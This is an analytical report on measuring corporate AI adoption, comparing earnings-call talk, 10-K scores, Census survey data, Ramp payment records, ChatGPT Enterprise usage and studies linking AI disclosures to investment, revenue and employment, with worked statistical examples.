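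Monsanto reports in *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls* that AI's share of these productivity sentences rose from 1.5% in the last quarter of 2022 to 15.6% in the last quarter of 2025. About 95% of the AI sentences concerned expected gains and about 5% concerned past or present gains, compared with 74% and 26% of the productivity sentences that did not mention AI. Speakers described productivity as increasing in 95% of the AI sentences and 75% of the others.

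The St. Louis Fed economists found the same heavy tilt toward the future in 2023 and in 2025. If executives had been moving from expected gains to realized ones, the 95% forward-looking share should have fallen by then. AI sentences grew tenfold as a share of all productivity sentences while the split stayed about the same, so sentences about past and present gains must have grown at a similar rate from a tiny base. They would still have made up less than 1% of all productivity sentences at the end of 2025.

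A company that expects gains from AI may already be using it. An executive who says "our engineers all have AI tools now, and we expect them to be much more efficient next year" is reporting adoption and forecasting its effect, and the model would probably record only the forecast. Executives also have a legal reason to speak in forecasts, since the safe harbor protects them but not statements of present fact. Slow gains are also normal for a new technology. Kalyani said in an interview for Lichtenberg's *Fed study* (2026) that technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and companies.

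The economists do not report how often the model's labels matched a human reader's. The 74% for ordinary productivity talk seems high, since executives spend much of a call reviewing the quarter that just ended. The model may have labeled some ongoing improvements as future ones, which would inflate the AI figure too. If it made similar mistakes with both, the gap of about 21 points between the two figures is more trustworthy than either one.

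### Companies that cite a number

Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley applied a stricter test, using AI to search call transcripts for companies that cited at least one quantifiable effect of AI. According to Axios' *Corporate AI adoption is getting real*, 13% of S&P 500 companies did so in the first quarter of 2025 and 25% in the first quarter of 2026. Among financial companies, the share rose from 15% to 40%. The toymaker Hasbro said that AI-assisted design had cut the time from concept to physical prototype by roughly 80%, and the tobacco company Altria reported halving the time needed to create marketing content.

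Most of the increase seems to have come within a few months. The share was 14% in the second quarter of 2025, according to The Corner's *25 per cent of S&P companies already reporting measurable benefits from AI*, and 15% in the third, according to Zentner and Wolfe (2026), in *Why the biggest AI opportunity is still ahead*. It reached 25% by early 2026 and was still about 25% in the second quarter. One flat quarter is not enough to show that growth has stopped, and the share kept rising, from 37% to 40%, among the companies that Morgan Stanley classes as AI adopters.

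A quarter of companies can cite numbers even though 95% of sentences about AI and productivity are about the future, because the first figure counts companies and the second counts sentences. For example, 100 companies might each say 20 sentences about AI and productivity. If 25 of them each devote four sentences to results and all the other sentences are forecasts, then 25% of the companies report a result, but only 5% of the sentences are about results. Morgan Stanley's count also includes benefits such as revenue growth and new lines of business, which a company can get from selling AI as well as from using it. That may be one reason technology companies were the most likely to cite a number, at 51% in the second quarter of 2026.

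The count also depends on the definition. Axios reports that analysts at Goldman Sachs did a similar exercise and found that only 10% of S&P 500 companies noted an effect of AI in specific use cases, although 70% were discussing AI and about half linked it to productivity. The two banks' figures, 25% and 10%, come from calls held at around the same time.

The Next Web's *A quarter of the S&P now claims measurable AI benefits* argues that a company that cites a benefit on a call has not published a measurement of it. An outsider can check a claim only if the company names the figure, the function it applies to and the baseline. Hasbro gave a figure and a function, but it is unclear from the quoted claim how many of its toys the 80% covers or how long a prototype took before. Numbers like these are still more informative than general enthusiasm, because the SEC or shareholders can more easily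 pursue a false one. They are weak evidence of the size of the gain, since companies choose which numbers to mention and have little reason to bring up a project that saved nothing.

### Calls compared with filings

In August 2023 the Financial Times used data from the search service AlphaSense to compare AI mentions in earnings calls and filings. Almost 40% of S&P 500 companies had mentioned AI or related terms on their latest calls, but only 16% had done so in the corresponding filings, according to the summary in Slashdot's *CEOs Extol Benefits of AI on Earnings Calls* (2023). The newspaper concluded that AI had yet to make a material difference to the vast majority of companies.

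That may have been true in 2023, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. For most companies, the corresponding filing would have been a 10-Q, which describes the business in much less detail than a 10-K and needs to update the risk factors only for material changes. In filings from 2017 to 2025, Karasan found AI passages in 39% of 10-Ks but only 16% of 10-Qs. A company could have discussed AI at length in its February 10-K and left it out of the August 10-Q without inconsistency.

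By 2025, earnings calls and annual reports differed mainly in tone. In a Financial Times analysis that The Irish Times republished that September, 374 of the S&P 500 companies had mentioned AI on calls in the previous 12 months, and 87% of the calls were wholly positive about it. Their annual reports described the risks in detail and the benefits vaguely. Coca-Cola's executives were enthusiastic about AI on a call in February 2025, when the company's main use of it was making a television commercial.

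Some of this contrast between 10-Ks and calls would exist even if every executive were candid, because companies must list risks in a 10-K but not on a call. The contrast therefore does not show which document better reflects what a company does with AI. But two researchers could reach opposite conclusions about the same company's attitude to AI in the same year if one scored its calls and the other scored its risk factors.

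## Comparing filings with surveys, payment records and usage records

The same executives are responsible for a company's 10-K and its earnings calls, so comparing the two cannot establish how much AI the company uses. Sources other than investor communications can help. The Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI, the payments company Ramp records which of its customers pay for AI, and OpenAI records how organizations use ChatGPT. In the autumn of 2026, about a quarter of businesses in the Census survey said they used AI, while more than half of Ramp's customers were paying for it.

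### The Census Bureau survey

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the main official source on AI use by US companies. The Census Bureau runs it every two weeks, and the results represent all US businesses with employees except farms, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025). Each round goes to about 200,000 of the roughly 1.2 million businesses in the sample, so a business receives the questions once every 12 weeks. Most do not reply. The response rate was around 10% for a special set of questions on AI, which still meant about 117,000 replies, according to slides on the National Academies website.

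Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the think tank EIG. But some respondents who answered no then told interviewers that they used AI in hiring, accounting or research, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. The Bureau therefore began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the share answering yes in November 2025 was 17.3%.

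The new survey wording raised measured AI adoption by about seven percentage points within weeks. The old measure had risen 6.3 points in the two years to October 2025, according to figures in Yu and colleagues. Joining the two series would therefore show a surge in adoption that comes mostly from the change of question. One Census economist told Ramp that the change meant restarting the record of AI's growth.

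Under the new question, the rate reached 24.6% for September 21 to October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026). In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that the rate among businesses with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7% over the six surveys to that date. In September 2025, under the old question, this group's rate was around 12%, and a chart from the asset manager Apollo seemed to show adoption by large companies slowing. The group's rate has risen steadily since the new series began.

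Because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since October 19, 2026, adding that this was formerly called AI. The change may have caused another break in the series, and the figures above predate it. If companies also adopt the new term in their filings, keyword lists written before 2026 will miss it.

The Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, and their answers have been fairly accurate. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% expected to at the beginning of 2025, and the rate of use at the end of June was in line with that. In late April 2026, 23.0% expected to use AI, slightly below the 24.6% that the Bureau measured in early October. Plans in filings predict adoption much less well, since most companies that go on to report AI use never announced a plan.

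Surveys aimed at executives find more adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the companies were actively using AI. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, yet on average they predicted a 1.4% gain in productivity over the next three. Executives on earnings calls also describe AI's gains almost entirely as future ones. The legal safe harbor for forecasts may encourage this on calls, but it gives them no reason to answer the same way in a survey, so they probably do believe that most of the gains are still to come.

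### Payments for AI and records of its use

Ramp provides corporate cards and bill payment, and counts a business as an AI adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product or service. It identifies these payments from merchant names and the line items on receipts. Ramp (2026) reports that 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for AI in September 2026, up 12.1 percentage points in a year. The data cover more than 85,000 US businesses. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes this as more than half of all businesses. That is a much stronger claim than the data support, because they cover only Ramp customers, and companies that choose a newer payments platform may be quicker to buy AI.

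Unlike surveys, payment records do not depend on what the person answering knows about AI or counts as AI. But they miss free tools and employees' personal accounts, so Ramp thinks its adoption rate is probably too low. They can also make adoption look deeper than it is, because a 500-person company where one employee expenses a chatbot subscription counts the same as one that runs its customer service on AI. Among Ramp customers that pay for AI, the median company spends $15.70 per employee per month, while the median within the top 1% spends $9,567.53, about 600 times as much. Ramp has since put more emphasis on spending per employee because, according to *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%", although Ramp's own index is still well below that.

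OpenAI can see how much organizations use ChatGPT after buying it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by OpenAI employees and paid contractors, studies ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that organizations buy and manage centrally, from January 2024 to March 2026. The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced for customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew about fourfold among organizations that had joined by June 2025, so about half of the total growth came from existing customers and would not appear in a count of adopters.

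The study also linked accounts to the stock tickers and financial data of US public companies, and compared 417 tickers with ChatGPT Enterprise to 11,784 without it. In 2024 the median adopter had 2,934 employees and the median non-adopter 424. Larger companies were more likely to adopt but used the product less per employee. Seven of the 417 had an account but sent no messages in the financial years covered, possibly because they signed up shortly before the year ended. They would already have been counted as adopters in payment records.

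Chatterji and colleagues warn that the companies they count as non-adopters may still use AI, since they might buy a competitor to ChatGPT Enterprise. Heavy use of an account is strong evidence that a company has adopted AI, but having no account is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

### Scoring 10-Ks from 1 to 5

The study of S&P 500 companies by Yu and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to check filings against these benchmarks. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini assign 4,463 scores to the 10-Ks of 510 companies from 2016 to 2025. They aimed to measure AI that companies have built into business processes, and deliberately gave little weight to chatbots that employees use as stand-alone tools.

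| Score | What the 10-K shows | Example from 2024 | Share in 2022 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI of the company's own, though it may discuss AI as a risk | Everest, an insurer, mentions AI regulation | 65.0% | 18.1% |
| 2 | Exploring AI or building the capacity to use it | Best Buy trains staff in AI | 8.2% | 15.3% |
| 3 | AI in particular products or processes, with no emphasis on financial effects | Fiserv, a payments company, uses AI against fraud | 21.9% | 45.2% |
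| 4 | AI in production, with stated expectations of savings or revenue | FedEx links AI to its efficiency program | 1.8% | 10.0% |
| 5 | AI central to strategy and financial performance | Meta uses AI to rank content and support advertisers | 3.1% | 11.4% |

In the main result, the share of companies scoring 4 or 5 rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025. Yu and colleagues label a score of 3 as a pilot phase, but that label doesn't seem to fit Fiserv, which wrote that it currently used AI for customer service, analytics and fraud. Karasan's rules would probably count that as current use. Counting companies that scored 3 as adopters too raises the rate to 27% in 2022 and 67% in 2025.

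The choice of cutoff also changes which sectors lead. In 2025, half of semiconductor companies scored 4 or 5, compared with 8% of banks, but 92% of banks scored at least 3, compared with 80% of semiconductor companies. The difference between a 3 and a 4 depends partly on whether the company says it expects AI to save or earn money. Two banks with the same fraud software could therefore get different scores if only one wrote about the savings.

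Of the 76 technology companies in the data, 62% scored 4 or 5 in 2025. They make up two-thirds of all companies with the top score of 5. The paper also gives two-thirds as their share of companies scoring 4 or 5, but its percentages imply about 47 of 107, or 44%. Outside technology and finance, the share of companies scoring 5 rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025.

Some technology companies' scores may reflect sales to AI developers. The score for Amphenol, which makes electronic connectors, rose from 1 in 2023 to 5 in 2025, while data centers were buying large quantities of its products. AI can be central to a company's financial performance under the rubric even if the company hardly uses AI.

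### Why agreement between sectors does not validate a company's score

To check the scores, Yu and colleagues averaged them within each sector and calculated the correlation between those averages and outside data. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. The correlation with the Census survey was 0.76 for 2023–2024, when the Bureau was still asking the old, narrower question. With Ramp's adoption rates it was 0.72 in 2023, 0.82 in 2024 and 0.87 in 2025. These high correlations support claims such as "software companies use more AI than utilities", but they do not show that the scores can distinguish one software company from another.

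Two invented sectors with three companies each show how this can happen. AI use here is the share of employees who use AI at work, and both columns list the companies in the same order.

| Sector | 10-K scores | AI use | Average score | Average AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3 | 30%, 40%, 50% | 4 | 40% |
| B | 3, 2, 1 | 10%, 20%, 30% | 2 | 20% |

The sector averages match perfectly. Sector A has twice the score of sector B and twice the AI use, so the correlation between sectors is 1. (With only two sectors it always is, if both measures put the same sector ahead.) Inside each sector the relationship runs the other way. The company with the highest score uses AI the least, and the correlation is −1. For all six companies together, the average score is 3 and average use is 30%. Multiplying each company's distance from the two averages and adding up the results gives 20, and the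 correlation is

20 ÷ √(10 × 1,000) = 0.2

where 10 and 1,000 are the sums of the squared distances for the scores and for AI use. An investor who picked the company with the highest score in sector A, expecting it to be the heaviest user, would have picked the lightest.

Scores based on filings can agree with other measures across sectors even when they rank individual companies badly, because averaging keeps what the companies in a sector have in common and cancels out their differences. Software companies, for example, do work that suits AI and also write about AI a great deal, so their sector ranks high on both kinds of measure. Assuming that a pattern among groups also holds among their members is known as the ecological fallacy. Within a sector, the pattern could plausibly be weak or even reversed, because a company that is behind its rivals has more reason to reassure investors about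 AI, while a heavy user may see its systems as routine or want to hide them from competitors.

The study's automobile group contained four companies in 2025: Tesla scored 5, General Motors and the parts maker Aptiv each scored 3, and Ford scored 1, for an average of 3. If the model had swapped Tesla's and Ford's scores, the average would still be 3, and no comparison between sectors could have revealed the mistake.

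Several scores look doubtful as measures of use. The meat producer Tyson Foods fell from 4 in 2023 to 1 in 2024 and stayed there, and Nasdaq fell from 5 in 2024 to 3 in 2025. Companies rarely remove AI from their operations that quickly, so changes in wording or inconsistent scoring are more likely explanations. Altria scored 1 every year through 2025 even though it cited time savings in marketing on an earnings call, but those savings may have come too late for its 2025 report.

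Apple also scored 1 in all ten years, which means that its 10-Ks gave no evidence of any current adoption. Apple has sold AI features under the name Apple Intelligence since 2024, so the score reflects how Apple writes its 10-K and is very weak evidence about its technology. Yu and colleagues take Apple's result as a sign that the scores work, because many observers think Apple lags behind its peers in AI. They also reviewed scores by hand and found them largely in line with common expectations, but they do not report how often a human reader would have given the same score.

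### Links with financial results

Another way to test the scores is to compare them with companies' financial results, and Yu and colleagues found few clear links between the two. Their main method follows each company over time and compares it with others in the same year, so the results depend on changes in individual companies' scores. The comparison between sectors did not test those changes.

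The clearest association is with net profit margin, which is profit as a share of revenue. Among companies outside technology, those scoring 3 had margins 2.7 percentage points lower than those scoring 1, and those scoring 5 had margins 12.6 points higher. Yu and colleagues describe this as a J-curve, in which margins dip while a company pays for new systems and rise once the systems work. Both the dip and the rise are uncertain, because the result for companies scoring 5 is based on only 19 companies, and the dip is no longer statistically significant once they account for what happened in each sector each year. Technology companies scoring 5 had margins about 5 points higher than those scoring 1, with no dip at the lower scores.

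They found no significant link between AI scores and capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Their explanation is that most companies buy AI as a service and record the cost as an operating expense. They also found no gain in productivity, measured as revenue per employee. Companies outside technology that scored 4 or 5 did no better than those scoring 1, and companies scoring 2 or 3 had about 4% less revenue per employee.

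This is weak evidence that AI does not raise productivity. If a score can fall from 4 to 1 without any change in technology, errors will tend to hide a real effect. Following each company over time makes the problem worse because much of the remaining variation is error. A few companies can also strongly affect the results. Outside the technology sector, deep adoption was at first associated with a 23% lower market value relative to assets. Much of that gap came from two companies, Align Technology and Paycom, whose share prices had fallen because of weak demand or slower growth. Without them the gap was 13%, and it almost disappeared after allowing for sector trends. Yu and colleagues present all these results as associations, not effects of AI.

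Chatterji and colleagues found a different relationship with productivity in OpenAI's data. Public companies with higher revenue per employee were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise in the following year. The two findings are compatible because more productive companies may adopt AI sooner without becoming more productive as a result, at least so far.

### Different companies and different uses

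The benchmarks also differ from the S&P 500 in company size. Most businesses in the Census survey are small, and Yu and colleagues note that Ramp's customers are mostly smaller companies, few of them in the S&P 500. Larger companies are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of businesses used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but 32% did when businesses were weighted by number of employees. The rate was 50–60% among very large companies in information, professional services and finance.

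Health care shows how much the mix of companies can matter. Its rate is above the national rate in the Census survey (27.6% against 24.6%) but well below average among Ramp's customers (42.5% against 55.9%). In the S&P 500, 31% of companies in health care equipment and services scored 4 or 5, compared with 21% overall. A correlation between sectors treats the Census and S&P 500 groups as the same industry, but the Census category includes many doctors' offices and other small providers, while the S&P 500 group consists of companies such as the insurer Humana and the device maker Medtronic.

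No outside figure is therefore a natural benchmark for the 21% that Yu and colleagues report. That share is about half the Census rate for businesses with at least 250 employees, even though most S&P 500 companies are far larger than that. This is probably because a business can answer yes to the Census question if it uses AI to draft job advertisements, while a score of 4 requires AI in production and expected financial results. A cutoff of 3 is closer to what the Census question covers, and the resulting 67% is above the Census rate, as expected for larger companies.

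Much of the AI use in large companies also seldom appears in a 10-K. Chatterji and colleagues found that in a given week, more than half of active ChatGPT Enterprise users write or edit documents with it, and nearly half use it for technical digital work. This use is spread over many tasks, so the company has no single project to announce. Early-career workers send about eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same company, while executives, who are responsible for the 10-K, send fewer than average. Use of free tools and personal accounts is even harder for a company to report, because its managers may not know about it.

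One measure can also capture a use of AI that another misses. Suppose a manufacturer's engineers use personal chatbot accounts, its marketing department pays for an image generator by corporate card, and its factory runs an inspection system built by its own staff. If the manufacturer were a Ramp customer, Ramp's data would include only the image generator. OpenAI's data on organizations would include none of these uses. A 10-K might mention only the inspection system, and a manager could answer yes on the Census survey because of any of the three.

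### Matching records company by company

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of what each company writes about AI in its 10-K with the AI it pays for or uses. Chatterji and colleagues come closest, because they linked ChatGPT Enterprise use to individual public companies and financial years. But they compared that use with figures such as revenue and employment, not with what the companies wrote about AI.

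Most of the data needed to compare filings with usage already exist. Yu and colleagues published a score for every company in every year, and OpenAI has matched its accounts to tickers. The main obstacle is confidentiality. OpenAI reports its results only in aggregate, and it used a random sample of the matched accounts to avoid revealing commercially sensitive information. Outside researchers cannot match the accounts themselves, but OpenAI could publish the correlation between the scores and usage within each sector without naming any customer.

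Such a study would be better at finding companies that understate their AI use than companies that exaggerate it. If a company with a score of 1 had thousands of employees using ChatGPT every week, its 10-K would clearly understate its AI use. A company with a score of 5 and no ChatGPT account might be exaggerating, but it might also be using Claude, Gemini or its own models. Researchers would need records from several AI suppliers to tell which.

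The study would also have to compare measures of the same kind of AI use. The 10-K scores are meant to capture AI built into business processes, while ChatGPT Enterprise usage data mostly cover employees asking for help with their own work, so the two could correlate weakly even if both were accurate. Payments for API access to models, which companies use to build AI into their own systems, would match the scores more closely. Ramp has such data for some of its customers, but few of them are in the S&P 500. A first test might therefore use smaller listed companies, which also file 10-Ks and are more likely to be Ramp customers.

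## Comparing AI talk with investment and financial results

Records of AI payments and usage are mostly confidential, but every listed company publishes what it spends, sells and earns. Researchers can therefore compare each company's figures with its AI talk, meaning how much it says about its own AI activity. A company that uses AI on any scale has to pay for it, but this spending is hard to identify because no accounting rule requires a separate line for AI and the money ends up in several parts of the accounts.

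### How AI spending appears in the accounts

Companies record capital expenditure as assets and spread the cost over the assets' useful life, while operating expenses reduce profit at once. Subscriptions and usage fees for AI models are mostly operating expenses, as are most salaries. US companies also report research and development (R&D) as an expense, but many retailers and banks report no R&D.

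Take an invented home-goods chain with $4 billion in revenue that spends $40 million on AI in one year.

| What the chain pays for | Cost | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscriptions for office staff | $12 million | Operating expense |
| Usage fees for a model that answers customers | $8 million | Operating expense |
| Consultants who train staff | $6 million | Operating expense |
| Engineers planning and maintaining a sales-forecasting system | $5 million | Operating expense |
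| Engineers writing and testing that system | $4 million | Software asset |
| Servers | $5 million | Capital expenditure |

Only $9 million of the $40 million becomes an asset. If the chain normally invests $200 million a year, AI raises that by 4.5%, and opening three fewer stores at $3 million each would cancel the increase. The other $31 million is reported with wages, rent and advertising in the chain's operating expenses, where an outsider cannot separate it.

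Some of that money then becomes another company's investment, because the cloud provider that runs the customer-service model buys servers to meet demand and records them as capital expenditure. A researcher comparing talk with capital expenditure would see a retailer that talks about AI but barely invests, although it pays for AI every month. Yu and colleagues gave this as the likely reason their 10-K scores were not linked to capital expenditure.

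Companies that build data centers do not report AI spending separately either. Alphabet reported $24 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2025, mostly on technical infrastructure. About 60% of that infrastructure spending went on servers and 40% on data centers and networking equipment. This breakdown does not show how much was spent on AI, because the same servers can run a search engine or a language model. Official statistics have the same limitation because they do not define an AI sector.

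### AI talk and capital investment

*AI Hype or Reality?* (Bass, Dueholm and colleagues, 2024), an early study by St. Louis Fed economists, compared the surge in AI talk on earnings calls after ChatGPT with the investment that companies reported in their 10-Ks. Capital and R&D spending had not risen to match the talk. Companies may have been talking about AI without adopting it, but the result would be the same if they had not yet started spending or were buying AI by subscription.

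One of the economists, Aakash Kalyani, has since said that the link did not exist in 2024 but has strengthened, according to Allwork.Space's *AI May Be Erasing The Value Of Its Own Productivity Gains* (2026). The evidence is in the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026), by Kalyani and Huiyu Li. They searched the calls of US public companies for sentences containing an AI term, counted the positive and negative words in those sentences, and divided the difference by the number of sentences in the whole call. A 400-sentence call with nine positive words and one negative word about AI would score (9 − 1) ÷ 400 = 0.02. A company counts as "AI positive" in a quarter if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average for the whole period since 2012.

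By the third quarter of 2025, almost 25% of companies were AI positive, up from near zero in 2016. Apple was among them, although Yu and colleagues gave its 10-Ks the lowest possible score for AI adoption. The economists compared growth in capital expenditure and R&D at AI-positive companies with growth at the rest. In 2023 investment grew more slowly at AI-positive companies, but in the first three quarters of 2025 it grew about 25 percentage points faster. R&D followed a similar pattern. Since early 2024, AI-positive companies have accounted for all the growth in capital investment by US public companies, while investment by the others has fallen slightly.

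The 25-point gap is a difference between two group totals, so a few very large companies can produce it. Suppose four companies in a group invest $100 billion each and another 100 invest $1 billion each. If only the four raise their spending, by 40%, the group's total rises 32%, from $500 billion to $660 billion, even though 96% of its companies invested no more than before.

Investment growth was nearly as concentrated. AI-positive companies added 11 percentage points to capital investment growth in 2025, and 10 of those points came from companies in the largest 1% by assets. For R&D, the largest 1% contributed 7 of 8 points. Most of the large companies' contribution came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and many other AI-positive companies did not raise investment significantly. The study is therefore good evidence that the biggest builders of AI infrastructure match their optimism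 with investment, but weak evidence about retailers or insurers that sound equally optimistic.

The economists suggest that smaller optimistic companies contribute indirectly, because their demand for AI services encourages the giants to build. The example of the home-goods chain fits this explanation. However, the economists' evidence comes from what executives say on earnings calls, so it does not independently confirm that the smaller companies are spending.

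### Whether more talk leads to more investment

One manufacturer might always talk about AI a great deal and invest heavily in technology, while another does little of either. Comparing the two suggests that talk is a sign of investment, but it does not show that the first company will invest more after a year in which it talks more than usual.

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, tested both relationships with about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025, excluding financial, software and IT services companies. Their talk score starts from the frequency of 142 AI terms in a company's reports and investor presentations. A model that processes both text and images then raises the score if the charts and slides do not support the claims beside them, such as when a stock picture accompanies a claim about algorithms.

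The investment score combines three measures: the share of a company's newly granted patents that are invention patents, which examiners scrutinize more than other kinds; the software, data and similar assets the company added to its balance sheet, relative to revenue; and the share of its payroll that goes to technical R&D staff.

Among companies in the same industry, those whose talk score was one standard deviation higher had an investment score about 0.05 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. When Wen and Guo followed each company over time, the figure dropped to 0.003, indistinguishable from zero, and they found no link in the three quarters after that either. Among companies that had more trouble raising money, more talk was followed by slightly less investment. Companies with high talk and low investment had also tended to promote blockchain and the metaverse in earlier years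 without later developing related businesses.

This is a reasonable warning against reading a jump in one company's AI talk as a sign of coming investment, but the test would miss a lot of real spending. The patent and payroll measures cover technology in general, so a company that moved engineers from other software to AI might not score any higher. They also leave out AI subscriptions. Patents take time to win, so a company that announced AI research before starting it would rarely have one granted within four quarters. The talk score also rises with exaggeration, which partly explains its weak link with investment.

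Wen and Guo classify 12.4% of their observations as AI washing. Their rule flags a company in a given quarter if its AI talk is in the top 30% for its industry and its investment over the next four quarters is in the bottom half. If talk and investment were unrelated, the rule would flag about 30% × 50% = 15% of observations. The 12.4% therefore doesn't measure how many companies mislead investors, because the rule would produce a figure of roughly that size unless talk and investment were strongly linked.

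Investors react to AI talk well before they can see any spending. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Corporate responses to generative AI* that most discussion of generative AI on calls soon after ChatGPT's release was positive and described some action the company was taking. Mirova's summary of the study, also titled *Corporate Responses to Generative AI*, reports that it covered 6,163 calls by 2,015 companies, and that more discussion was associated with larger share-price moves and heavier trading around the call. This shows that investors found the discussion informative, but it does not test whether the companies later did what they described. In Wen and Guo's data, talk was associated with higher returns in the days around an earnings announcement but not over the following 180 days, when the investment score was the better predictor of returns.

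### Revenue, profit and employment

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, looked for AI's effects in the accounts of 13,331 listed companies around the world from 2010 to 2025. They searched earnings calls for AI terms and had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether each sentence, read with its neighbors, showed that the company was deploying, piloting or investing in AI. The trucking company XPO's statement that it had deployed AI models to improve freight flows counted, but the chipmaker Infineon's remark that AI was an "extremely attractive opportunity" did not. The model's labels matched human labels on 87.2% of 500 sentences.

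A company becomes a "sustained" adopter in the quarter of its second such call in a row, and it keeps that status from then on. The rule screens out companies that mention a project once because an analyst asked. It still counts companies on the basis of pilots or hiring for AI projects, which stricter definitions of current use would exclude. Of the 13,331 companies, 2,756 became sustained adopters.

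Adopters were larger than other companies to begin with, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of AI with the effect of size. Rice and Guerrini looked for a match for each adopter among companies that never adopted AI, in the same sector and quarter and with similar size, profit margins, debt and recent growth. They found acceptable matches for 1,296 adopters. Over the three years after adoption, the adopters' employment grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly than their matches', and their revenue about 1.1 points more slowly. Before adoption, employment in the two groups had grown at similar rates.

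The results changed after ChatGPT's release. The table shows adopters' yearly growth relative to their partners'.

| Yearly growth in | Before ChatGPT (percentage points) | After ChatGPT (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.34 (not significant) | −0.69 |
| Revenue | −1.75 | +0.73 (not significant) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.44 | +1.59 (borderline) |

Rice and Guerrini interpret the earlier figures as the dip of a J-curve and the later ones as early signs that generative AI is replacing labor. The second interpretation needs more caution. About half of the gain in revenue per employee after ChatGPT comes from slower staff growth, and the rest comes from a rise in revenue that could be due to chance. Companies that plan to cut jobs also have a reason to talk about AI, because doing so makes the cuts sound like progress. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that matching cannot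 rule out restructuring plans that coincide with AI talk.

The two columns also describe partly different companies. Companies that became adopters before late 2018 affect only the first column, and those that became adopters after ChatGPT's release affect only the second. A difference between early and late adopters could therefore look like a change in AI's effects.

*AI Disclosure Dynamics in Large Global Corporations* (Galani, Rotaru and Dumitru, 2026) found almost no link between how often much larger companies mentioned AI and how fast they grew. The study counted AI references in annual, sustainability and other reports from 2020 to 2024, excluding generic statements and near-duplicates. It covered 284 of the top 300 companies in the Fortune Global 500, a ranking by revenue. The number of references more than doubled, from 1,371 to 2,992. The correlation between a company's references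 and its growth that year was 0.003 for revenue, 0.066 for profit and −0.017 for employment. References did not predict revenue, profit or employment growth the following year either.

There were two exceptions. Companies that wrote more about generative AI had slightly higher revenue growth the next year, by about 0.12 percentage points for ten references compared with one. Companies in the top 5% for AI references had employment growth 7.6 percentage points lower the next year. Galani and colleagues ran many tests, and a few would look significant by chance, so neither result is strong.

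Their findings do not contradict Rice and Guerrini's, because their test could not have detected effects that small. The p-value they report for employment implies about 780 observations, and with that many a correlation must exceed roughly 0.07 to stand out from chance. Suppose that half of companies adopt AI, that adoption lowers growth by 1 percentage point, and that growth has a standard deviation of 15 points across companies. The correlation would then be only

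0.5 × 1 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.03

where 0.5 is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable that splits companies evenly. Rice and Guerrini could find an effect of this size because they had far more data and compared similar companies. What Galani and colleagues do show is that counting AI references is useless for predicting how fast a giant company will grow next year.

AI can also make a company more productive without raising its revenue. Serdar Ozkan, who worked with Kalyani on the St. Louis Fed's study of productivity talk, told Fortune that as AI makes some things more abundant, they will probably become less valuable. If a marketing agency uses AI to produce 200 campaigns a year instead of 100, and competition halves the price, its revenue per employee stays the same and its clients get the benefit. About 95% of the AI sentences in the St. Louis Fed study concerned future productivity, so most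 executives aren't claiming that the gains have arrived.

### Why the results differ

The clearest disagreement is between the San Francisco Fed, which found a large investment gap, and Wen and Guo, who found a near-zero link. They differ mainly because they studied different companies and weighted them differently. The San Francisco Fed added up dollars, so four companies building huge amounts of AI infrastructure dominate its result. Wen and Guo weighted companies equally and excluded the industries most like those four. If the San Francisco Fed had done the same, its gap would probably have shrunk a lot, since its own breakdown shows that smaller optimistic companies contributed little. The four companies probably also explain the change since 2024, because they raised their spending so sharply.

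A link between AI disclosures and financial results can also come mostly from companies' industry and size. Larridin, a vendor that publishes scores of companies' AI adoption, found that every score it built from disclosures was associated with later revenue growth. The link with its composite scores largely faded once it compared companies of similar size in the same sector. This second result is fairly credible because a vendor has little reason to publish a finding that weakens its own product.

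How researchers measure the text also matters. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* found that companies' claims about their own AI were linked with later AI patents, while keyword counts were not. Similarly, when Rice and Guerrini kept only the sentences their model was most confident about, the shortfall in employment growth rose from 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points and the shortfall in revenue growth from 2.0 to 4.0. These figures come from a simpler method that gives larger estimates throughout. Misread sentences may hide part of the difference between adopters and others. But the stricter rule left only 633 pairs, and those companies may have been different from the rest.

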